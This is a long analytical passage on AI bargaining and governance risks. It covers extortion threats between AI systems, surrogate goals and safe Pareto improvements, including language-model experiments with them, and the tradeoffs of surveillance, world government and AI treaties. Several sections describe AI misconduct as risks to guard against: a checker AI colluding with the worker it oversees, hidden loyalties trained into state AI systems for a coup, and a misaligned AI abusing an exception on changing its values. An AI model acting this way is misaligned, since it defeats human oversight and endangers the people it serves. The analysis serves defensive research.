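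A war's total effect on suffering is less clear, because it depends on what, if anything, colonises space afterwards. People who want humanity to survive have reason to prevent any such war, while people who prioritise reducing suffering have most reason to worry about threats.

### How extortion works

Extortion is a threat to cause something the target hates, made to win a concession. With invented numbers, it could go as follows:

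1. B looks for something that A hates and that B can do cheaply. Creating a certain number of suffering minds would cost B 2, and A would consider it as bad as losing 50.
2. B demands 10 from A and commits itself to creating those minds if A refuses. Without the commitment, A might not believe the threat, because once A has refused, carrying it out only costs B another 2.
3. A decides whether to pay. Losing 10 is better than losing 50, but paying also teaches others that threats against A work.
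4. If A refuses and B can't back out, B creates the suffering minds. Both are then worse off than if B had never made the threat.

The threat is worth making for B if B expects A to give in more than one time in six. If A gives in half the time, B gains 4 on average and A loses 30, with 5 from payments and 25 from threats that B carries out.

A could announce that it will never give in. If B believes this before committing itself, B has no reason to make the threat. But B might think A is bluffing, or might already have committed itself. If A has committed to refusing and B has committed to punishing refusal, their commitments clash like the two demands for 60%.

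#### Why caring about people creates a target

An AI that cares about people gives rivals a reason to threaten people. Such threats would not work on an AI that only wanted paperclips. A rival would have to threaten its paperclips, and destroying those need not cause any suffering. Successful alignment could therefore make this kind of s-risk more likely, even if it avoided every near miss. Sotala and Gloor warn against making the reduction of suffering an AI's backup goal for the same reason.

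An AI that is indifferent to people still isn't safer overall, since it could cause extinction or vast suffering without any threat from a rival, and it would have no moral objection to threatening others. Extortion is most dangerous when an AI that cares about people has something worth taking and shares the world with a ruthless rival.

#### Could threats outweigh the good in the future?

Forethought expects people and AI systems with different values to gain enormously from trade. For example, someone who wants a thriving Milky Way and someone who cares equally about every galaxy could each get nearly everything they want. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that threats could undo much of these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably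 think the world is worse than it would be if Alice had never existed.

Even a small number of executed threats could do great damage if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on carrying out threats, and each unit of the other 99% produces one unit of value. If each unit spent on threats does 50 units of harm, the harm cancels about half of the future's value. At 99 units it cancels all of it, and above that the future is worse than an empty one.

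A high ratio of this kind doesn't have to come from a suffering-focused view. Some harms may take fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. Or there may be a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be. Forethought thinks a future with a small share of executed threats would probably still be mostly great if value has an upper limit, goods and bads count together, and bads don't weigh much more than goods. On most of the other views it considers, a mostly great future becomes uncertain or unlikely.

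Threats do damage even when nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats. It isn't obvious that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented this, or that such a system would last.

Forethought doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and says it hasn't studied threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them. Still, the argument gives upside-focused people a strong reason to work on a problem studied mainly by suffering-focused researchers. Forethought thinks society should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

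### Surrogate goals

In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed a defence called a surrogate goal, an extra goal that someone gives an AI to draw threats away from what they really care about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a businessman, Bob, whose rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI make his decisions, and he tells it to object just as strongly to Alice burning $100 of her own money. Alice can then threaten to burn money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

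In the earlier example, A could learn to treat some harmless waste of B's resources as if it were a loss of 50. If B also loses 2 from the waste and A still gives in half of the time, B again gains 4 on average. A's real loss falls from 30 to 5, because nobody creates suffering minds.

A surrogate goal works only if B knows about it and believes that A really has it. A also has to give in to threats against the surrogate as often as it would to threats against the original target. If it gave in less often, B would go back to threatening people, and if it gave in more often, B would have a reason to make more threats. DiGiovanni suggests having A care slightly more about the surrogate than about the original target, so that B has a reason to threaten the surrogate instead.

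A surrogate goal doesn't weaken the threatener's position the way a vow never to give in does, so the threatener has less reason to resist it. It also doesn't require anyone to agree on what a fair deal would be. For someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, a surrogate goal could remove most of the harm of extortion. But the AI may still hand over resources, so someone who wants good people to control most of the future's resources would still have reason to worry.

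### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off however the bargaining goes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the general idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert.

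Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert and whether to send an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will choose to arm. If both then claim the desert, a devastating war follows. The parliaments don't know how likely war is, because they don't know how their commissions will bargain.

The parliaments can still improve matters by telling their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were as bad as the war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions still face a choice with the same structure, so they should make the same claims as before. If those claims would have led to war, they now lead to a harmless dispute between unarmed leaders.

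The guarantee depends on two assumptions. Commissions never choose an option when another would be better for them whatever the other side does, and they make corresponding choices in games that differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Neither assumption requires estimating the chance of war.

#### Replacing the war

Agents can also keep their usual strategies and change only what happens if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) call this renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each side runs a program that makes its usual demands. If the demands clash, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, and both accept it if the proposals match. In the example with the doomsday device, the two agents might agree to compete for control without it.

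They might also accept the result of a simulated war. In the example where A puts its chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 70%, A demands 60 and B demands 50, so they fail to agree. A simulation would then award the whole prize to one of them. By its own estimate, A can expect 80 instead of 60, and B can expect 70 instead of 50, because neither loses 20 by fighting. Nobody else gets hurt, although the two still disagree about who is stronger.

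*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds the possibility of payments. In its version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The two drivers' payoffs therefore total −18 in a crash and 6 in every other outcome.

The drivers could write down their choices instead of driving. If both write "dare", they choose a peaceful outcome but pay 24 to an outside investor, which leaves each of them with −9, the same as in a crash. They therefore have the same reasons for caution and should make the same choices as they would when driving. Before choosing, they sell the investor the right to this possible payment. If each driver has a one-in-six chance of daring, the payment has a one-in-36 chance of falling due, so the right to it is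 worth about 0.67. The drivers keep that money whatever happens.

This scheme requires an investor who can't influence the drivers and drivers who can always pay. Those conditions could be hard to meet if the drivers are AI systems fighting for control of the world.

#### Why agents might not use them

Even if both sides know that a deal would help everyone, they may not accept it. If failed bargaining leads only to a simulated war, A might be more reckless and demand 90 instead of 60. B would then have reason to refuse the arrangement.

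DiGiovanni's agenda discusses two possible rules against this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. An AI might demand 60 from everyone because it expects to have a safety net, when it would demand only 50 without one. This satisfies participation independence but breaks foreknowledge independence. Researchers don't yet know which rule agents would insist on.

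The agents also have to choose the same arrangement. Some arrangements may be better for A and others better for B, so the original bargaining problem could return. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found conditions under which agents would each choose the same one, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. But their proof assumes that agents commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different choices. It also assumes that agents don't expect those who refuse the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it.

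Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for safe Pareto improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. When they allowed payments, improvements existed much more often and were worth much more, but the choice between them tended to be more contentious, because every payment that helps one player costs the other. Random games may differ a lot from the conflicts that powerful AI systems would face, so these results are better evidence of the methods' relative strengths than of how often they would prevent a war.

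Early decisions could also rule out these methods by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. This rule seems a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human. The exception would need careful design, because a misaligned AI might try to abuse it.

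Timing matters because an AI may already have made its demands without considering how the safety net would affect others. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he does not think this is overwhelmingly likely. If he is right, extra work on these improvements will often change nothing. Its value depends on the cases where a hasty commitment would otherwise have ruled them out.

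### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They knew of no earlier experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its online directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn its own money. The models had to decide whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario.

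A good surrogate goal should make a model give in to both threats equally often. The researchers compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired answers.
- **A three-step procedure** had a model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation.
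- **A trained translator** followed the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

Each step of the procedure took place in a separate conversation, so when the model chose its response, its input contained only an ordinary threat and nothing to show that the real one was harmless. With that information, the model might have given in less often, and a threatener would have had reason to go back to the original threat.

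Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure both matched the models' usual responses closely and did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. On 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Side effects matter because an AI that cared too much about burning money might waste effort preventing it everywhere.

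In early trials of the experiment, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions before the models' responses varied sensibly enough to test. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These results make surrogate goals look technically feasible in simple cases. But the models could only give in or refuse, and no second AI chose which threat to make, so the experiment didn't test the crucial prediction that a threatener would switch to the harmless threat. The models were also old by 2026, since the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Newer models may follow the instructions more reliably, but they may also be better at recognizing that a threat is harmless.

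A real conflict would raise harder questions. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that a target might run its own advertisements to counter an attack on its reputation, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. DiGiovanni informally observed that models available in 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with extensive background material. In his agenda, he calls for systematic tests of whether models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements.

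### Could more cooperative AI backfire?

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers more cooperative AI valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future. Its value depends on what "cooperative" means. An AI that makes concessions more readily will avoid some fights, but it will also attract more threats. One that insists on its idea of a fair share could clash with another that disagrees about what is fair. Safe Pareto improvements avoid both problems if they leave each side's demands unchanged.

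Collusion is a more serious concern. Suppose a company uses one AI to check another's work. If the two can make binding agreements, the worker could offer the checker something in return for overlooking its misbehaviour. The company would then lose the protection of that check. A rule that helps two AI systems trust each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma could also help them collude in this way.

Safe Pareto improvements do not protect people outside the agreement, because they guarantee only that the parties to it do at least as well as before. Two AI systems might agree to divide the world peacefully and leave nothing for humanity. People would usually be safer under such an agreement than in an AI war, but they might be safer still if neither system trusted the other enough to act against humanity.

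Peace could also leave AI systems with more resources to use in ways that cause suffering. In the original example, avoiding a fight saves 40 units of resources. If the AI systems' ordinary industry caused one unit of suffering for every ten units of resources, those savings would add 4 units of suffering. Peace would still reduce suffering overall if the fight, including any threats carried out in it, would have caused more than 4 units. Deliberate cruelty could be far worse than neglect, so even a small chance of threats being carried out might be enough for peace to reduce expected suffering.

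Developers can reduce the danger of collusion by choosing which kinds of cooperation to encourage. Training an AI to avoid destructive threats and consider harmless substitutes for war need not make it willing to keep secrets from its overseers. But methods for making commitments credible are harder to restrict to good uses, because they can support extortion threats and conspiracies as well as peace agreements.

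## Do surveillance and central control trade extinction for dystopia?

A strong enough world authority could stop rival AI systems from going to war and small groups from building weapons that could kill billions of people. But if that authority became a tyranny, it might be impossible to remove. Central control could therefore reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of a permanent dystopia.

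### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

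Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from everyday materials. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it, and punishment would not have deterred everyone. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, the other eight could each destroy a city.

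The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
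- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom sees little hope of changing everyone's motives or halting technology in general, so he concludes that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance could protect the world against most black balls. Policing would deal with dangerous individuals, and global governance with states, for example if a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. Some dangers would require both, since a pandemic that killed billions could start in a single country without controls.

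Bostrom illustrates the policing with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that covering the whole world would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global economic output.

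#### What Bostrom does and doesn't conclude

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not judge whether intensive surveillance and global governance would be good overall. He acknowledges that they could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority enforce conformity. He writes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could permanently end political progress.

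Waiting for a clear threat before building a surveillance system might not work. Bostrom thinks there could be only hours or days of warning, while the system would take years to build. Agreements between states are slow too. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes a ban on superintelligent AI, mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START arms treaty in 1991. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might still be safer than one rushed through during a crisis.

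The hypothesis covers any devastating disaster, not only extinction. Bostrom counts a disaster as devastating if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or as a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Humanity would probably recover from most disasters of that size, so preventing them would lower the risk of extinction much less than it would lower the risk of devastation. That difference matters to anyone who would accept a risk of permanent tyranny in exchange for preventing these disasters.

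### How a tyranny could become permanent

Totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of people's lives, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones did not last long. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks most of the evidence suggests that the world was lucky, rather than that such regimes are bound to fail.

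Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions of people starved. Reform came later, under leaders who were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Caplan thinks they changed their minds mainly because freer countries existed alongside the totalitarian ones. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, but it would then fall behind its rivals and eventually become too weak to resist them.

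A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind other countries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving abroad.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would by itself make such regimes last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin already kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the greater threat to a regime is a secret sceptic inside the ruling party who might one day lead it, so he worries more about brain scans that could expose sceptics, genetic selection for obedience, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. On this argument, a world government is more dangerous than Bostrom's cameras, and having both is worse than having either alone.

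Caplan gives rough probabilities that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
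| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures imply that Caplan gives political unification at most about a 20% chance, since a higher chance would push his overall estimate above 5%. He admits the numbers involve guesswork, but prefers them to calling every risk "serious". In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

#### What AI changes

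AI could remove each of the usual ways a tyranny ends, starting with the ruler's death. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that AI systems need not age or die. They could preserve a ruler's values with digital error correction, and anyone who controlled them could reset them to an earlier version if their goals began to drift. A dictator's values could then outlast the dictator without any medical breakthrough.

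Dictators also risk defection, because they need soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to shoot a crowd or may join a rebellion. If AI did these jobs, a regime could survive with very few willing supporters. AI could also read every message and watch every meeting within the ruling party, which might expose the secret sceptics that Caplan thinks ordinary surveillance would miss.

Finally, AI could remove outside rivals by giving one country or company an overwhelming lead. A Forethought podcast discusses whether the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could become a de facto world government. Caplan thought in 2008 that nobody could keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough for long enough. Rival AI companies have so far tended to catch up quickly, which supports his view. But a lead might last longer if the leader's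 AI did most of the research needed to extend it.

### AI-enabled coups

A dictatorship could also arise without a world government or a popular movement. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. Plotters have always had to persuade part of the army to help them and most of the rest not to interfere. They would need far fewer people if they controlled the AI systems the government relied on.

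They might gain that control openly, if a head of state ordered the army to adopt AI that obeyed only the head of state. They might also gain it secretly, by training a hidden loyalty into systems that otherwise behaved normally. Or the leaders of an AI company might keep their strongest system for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers. Tom Davidson of Forethought has drawn attention to this danger, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration as its second-biggest problem, according to Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*.

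Spreading powerful AI more widely would make it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming lead. But it could make some coups easier, because a small group with strong hacking tools might disrupt a government at a critical moment. It might therefore be safest for several institutions to have strong AI and watch one another, with tighter limits on who can use its most dangerous abilities.

### Dystopia without vast suffering

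A tyranny confined to Earth could permanently destroy most of humanity's potential without being an s-risk. It wouldn't have to be especially violent. Caplan suggests that drugs or genetic engineering might make people so docile that they wanted to do what their government asked, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. At the other extreme, he quotes the torturer in George Orwell's *1984*, who promises "progress towards more pain". Caplan says an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

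A regime that feared all change might never leave Earth, and someone who cared only about reducing suffering might then prefer it to a free civilisation that spread through space. But a free civilisation can discover that it is mistreating some kind of being and stop, while a permanent tyranny might have nobody able to object.

Suppose that a free civilisation would cause 100 units of suffering on average (all the numbers here are invented). A tyranny that stayed on Earth would cause 2 units, and one that expanded would cause 2,000, because nobody could make it treat its digital workers better. If one tyranny in ten expanded, the average tyranny would cause about 202 units, even though nine in ten would cause far less suffering than a free civilisation. If about one in twenty expanded, the average tyranny would cause as much suffering as the average free civilisation. Suffering-focused people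 would therefore worry mainly about whether a tyranny would ever expand, while upside-focused people would lose almost everything they hoped for either way.

### How much dystopia risk is worth accepting?

Count a good future as 1, extinction as 0 and a dystopia as −d. Suppose central control lowers the chance of extinction by a and raises the chance of dystopia by b. The chance of a good future then changes by a − b, and the change in expected value is:

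(a − b) × 1 + b × (−d) = a − b(1 + d)

Control is worthwhile only if a is greater than b(1 + d). The added risk of dystopia, b, is multiplied by 1 + d because dystopia replaces a good future worth 1 with one worth −d. The table shows how much added risk of dystopia would cancel out a five-percentage-point cut in extinction risk.

| How bad the dystopia is | d | Added risk that cancels the benefit |
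|---|---|---|
| Half as good as a good future | −0.5 | 10 points |
| No better or worse than extinction | 0 | 5 points |
| As bad as a good future is good | 1 | 2.5 points |
| Nine times as bad as a good future is good | 9 | 0.5 points |
| Ninety-nine times as bad | 99 | 0.05 points |

Someone who expects even a free future to contain a lot of suffering should be more cautious about control. If they value the free future at only 0.1 instead of 1, and the dystopia still at −9, control must cut extinction risk by more than 91 percentage points for each point it adds to the risk of dystopia. Adding half a point would require a cut of over 45 points. If they consider the free future bad on balance, preventing extinction counts against control.

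On Caplan's estimates, full world government looks like a poor trade. The risk of lasting totalitarianism is 24.9 percentage points higher if the number of countries falls to one than if it does not fall. If unification caused the whole difference, it would have to cut extinction risk by more than 24.9 points to be worthwhile, even with d at zero. With d at 9, it would have to cut the risk by more than 249 points, which is impossible.

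This comparison probably overstates the harm of central control. Unification and totalitarianism might share a cause, such as a world war, and a regime that collapsed after 1,000 years would do far less damage than a permanent one. But control may also prevent fewer disasters than expected. Caplan points out that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Totalitarian governments are worse at noticing dangers, although they can mobilise quickly against those they take seriously.

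### International projects, treaties and limits

Recent proposals for governing AI would centralise much less power than a world government. They differ in how much they might lower extinction risk and in what kind of power they would create.

#### A single international project

Several countries could build AGI together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its design for such a project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and owned a global network of communications satellites. The paper argues that AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes, so a jointly owned business is a better model than a weapons programme or a physics laboratory.

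MacAskill thinks most of the benefit of an international AGI project would come from its monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests looking for the most politically feasible arrangement that has both features, though he isn't confident about all the details.

A monopoly could end the race to build AGI, which might leave more time to make it safe. But whoever captured the project would face no rival. Whether a monopoly adds to the risk of dystopia depends on the alternative. Suppose the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 4% if one country builds AGI alone, 2% if an international project does, and 1% if several companies in different countries do. The international project would then lower the risk by two percentage points compared with the national one, and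 raise it by one point compared with the companies. With d at 9, the international project would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than ten points to be better than leaving AGI to the companies.

#### A treaty against superintelligence

A treaty could instead stop everyone from building the most dangerous systems. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a detailed proposal titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. People could keep using current, safe AI, and the halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

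The dystopia risk worth accepting for such a treaty depends heavily on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose two people both set d at 9, but one thinks the treaty would cut extinction risk from 40% to 20%, and the other, from 2% to 1%. The first should support the treaty if it adds less than two percentage points of dystopia risk, and the second only if it adds less than a tenth of a point. They could therefore disagree about the treaty even if they are equally afraid of tyranny.

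The treaty would also require much less intrusion than the High-tech Panopticon. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which inspectors could monitor without watching people in their homes. Restricting research is harder, because ideas spread more easily than hardware and a government might use the restrictions to silence critics. But the treaty would deny everyone, including governments, the technology that could do most to make a tyranny permanent. It might therefore lower the risk of dystopia as well as extinction, as long as no government kept a secret project going.

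#### Limits on capability

A looser agreement would let developers continue up to a certain level of capability and pass it only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. This would probably reduce extinction risk less than a complete halt would, but governments might find it easier to accept, and it would leave several developers competing with one another.

The agreement would need a measure of capability that developers couldn't easily manipulate and a body to decide when to raise the limit. The largest companies might use that body to shut out competitors. A rule that bound companies but not armies or intelligence agencies could make coups more likely, because governments would then control the strongest systems.

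### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Governments have often used real dangers to justify powers that they later kept. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) calls this the "Stomp Reflex" and warns that a threat of human extinction would be the perfect excuse for it. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution and supports much of the country's surveillance today. Emergency powers also helped bring down the Weimar Republic in Germany.

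Nuclear weapons policy is the nearest precedent for policy on extinction. Cremer and Kemp argue that fear of a sudden nuclear war made the United States less democratic without clearly making it safer. That fear gave the president sole power to order a nuclear attack and justified unprecedented secrecy in the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. Such powers may make governments respond worse, or countries with many of them may differ in other ways, such as having weaker institutions, so the study doesn't settle whether the powers caused the extra deaths. Cremer and Kemp also say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

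Cremer and Kemp's criticism of Bostrom is partly fair. They call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution", although he declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the harms. But he writes in his paper's summary for policymakers that protection against some inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". An aspiring autocrat could quote that line and leave out the reservations. Cremer and Kemp also point out that powerful states, arms industries and large technology companies often create the dangers, so surveillance of ordinary citizens would leave those most responsible in control of the system.

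They would rather ban or delay dangerous technologies, and they think researchers dismiss this option too quickly. For example, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 convention against altering the environment for hostile purposes seems to have stopped most further research. Bans need enforcement too, so they don't avoid central control completely. But inspecting a few large facilities is much less dangerous than recording everyone, and it may be enough for technologies that require such facilities.

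### Safeguards on central power

Governments can limit the danger by controlling only what they need to. Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own DNA-making machine. These measures protect against fewer threats than the High-tech Panopticon does, but they would be little use to a dictator.

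Another safeguard is shared control, as in the surveillance system Bostrom describes, which works only if several independent parties give permission. If three parties each have a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse and decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.1%, but it could be close to 10% if one government appoints all of them. Sharing control also makes legitimate action harder. If each party independently approves 95% of justified searches, all three will approve only about 86%.

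Such a system could also protect privacy by giving each official only the information they need and hiding people's identities until an investigation requires them. For AI, an inspector might check how much computing power a data centre had used without reading anything its customers wrote. Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to surveillance that is both effective and hard to misuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build it.

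Emergency powers need expiry dates because their risks accumulate. Suppose they have a 0.1% chance each year of turning into a permanent dictatorship. Over five years, this adds about half a percentage point of dystopia risk, which, with d at 9, a five-point cut in extinction risk would justify. Over 50 years, it adds about 4.9 points, and the powers would have to cut extinction risk by almost 49 points. An expiry date works only if a court or parliament can still enforce it, so the powers should never include control over those institutions. AI systems that work for the police and army could also refuse illegal orders, and outside auditors could test these systems for hidden loyalties.

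Caplan would keep many independent countries, let individuals use new technology freely, and heavily scrutinize how governments use it. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary people to have a say in which risks to accept, because they too would live under any system of control. Public deliberation is slow, which is a serious drawback if a warning leaves only days to act. It is better suited to deciding in advance which powers a government may use and when those powers end.

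### The dangers of too little control

Refusing central control is risky too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, even someone very afraid of tyranny has reason to accept fairly strong controls. Caplan agrees that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he objects that people have often exaggerated such dangers, and that moderation has usually served them better than they expected.

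Competition could also lead to a bad future without any catastrophe. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were often less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their societies supported more people and won fights over land. Digital minds might evolve to work harder because they enjoyed it more or because they were more afraid of failing. Competition would favour the happier version only if it also worked better. In an extreme case, digital minds might stop being conscious.

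Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or defences good enough for each society to ignore its competitors. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that strong cooperation then fails too, and a 50% chance that defences are then also too weak. Multiplying these gives a 21% chance that none of the three exists. If an evolutionary future is inevitable in that case, its probability is at least 21%. Assadi does not say whether this future would be good or bad, and warns that trying to prevent it could create other serious risks.

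The earlier calculation can reverse if competition might also lead to a bad future. Suppose central control adds one point of risk of permanent tyranny but removes three points of risk that competition produces an equally bad future. The total risk of dystopia then falls by two points, and control is worthwhile even if it does nothing to prevent extinction. But if competition would have produced a good future, control raises the risk of dystopia by one point, and with d at 9 it must cut the risk of extinction by more than ten points to be worthwhile.

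## Which other measures reduce both risks?

Some measures unrelated to AI alignment or pandemics might also reduce both risks, because they act on conditions that make many kinds of disaster more likely, such as escalating conflict, vengeful leaders and indifference to other beings. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) compares these conditions to a poor diet, which raises the risk of many illnesses.

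Three questions help to judge any such measure:

1. Does it make humanity more likely to survive?
2. Does it reduce suffering in the futures where humanity survives?
3. Who would object, and why?

Expected suffering can still rise even if the answer to the first two questions is yes. In an earlier example, humanity had a 90% chance of survival, and each percentage point added to that chance offset a cut of about 1% in the suffering in surviving futures. A measure that added one point and cut suffering in those futures by 3% would therefore reduce expected suffering, but one that added three points and cut it by 1% would increase expected suffering. A measure with strong opponents may also last only until they gain power.

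The table gives rough judgements of direction, not of how large the effects are or how easily anyone could achieve them.

| Measure | Chance of survival | Suffering if humanity survives | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing great-power war | Higher | Lower | People who fear that peace would reward an aggressor |
| Better political institutions | Probably higher | Probably lower | Rulers who would lose power, and people who distrust the countries promoting reform |
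| Keeping cruel or ruthless people from power | Higher | Lower | Defenders of privacy and civil liberties |
| Wider moral concern for animals and digital minds | Little direct effect | Probably lower, but possibly higher | The meat industry, and people who want to put humans first |
| Slowing AI development | Probably higher | Probably lower | AI companies, and people waiting for medical advances |
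| Rules for space settlement | Higher from arms control, lower if they delay a refuge | Lower if they prevent cruelty | Space companies, and people who want settlements soon |

### Preventing great-power war

A war between great powers could kill much of humanity, and the fear of one pushes countries to rush the development of weapons and AI. Baumann (2020) argues in *Common ground for longtermists* that conflict on this scale raises the risk of extinction and is a key risk factor for s-risks. Countries used to compromise may also find it easier to settle later disputes over AI and space without threats.

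Knutsson suggests helping the victims of today's wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. Such help relieves suffering now and makes aggression less rewarding in future. It could also prolong a war or draw in a nuclear power, but refusing to help could teach aggressors that threats work.

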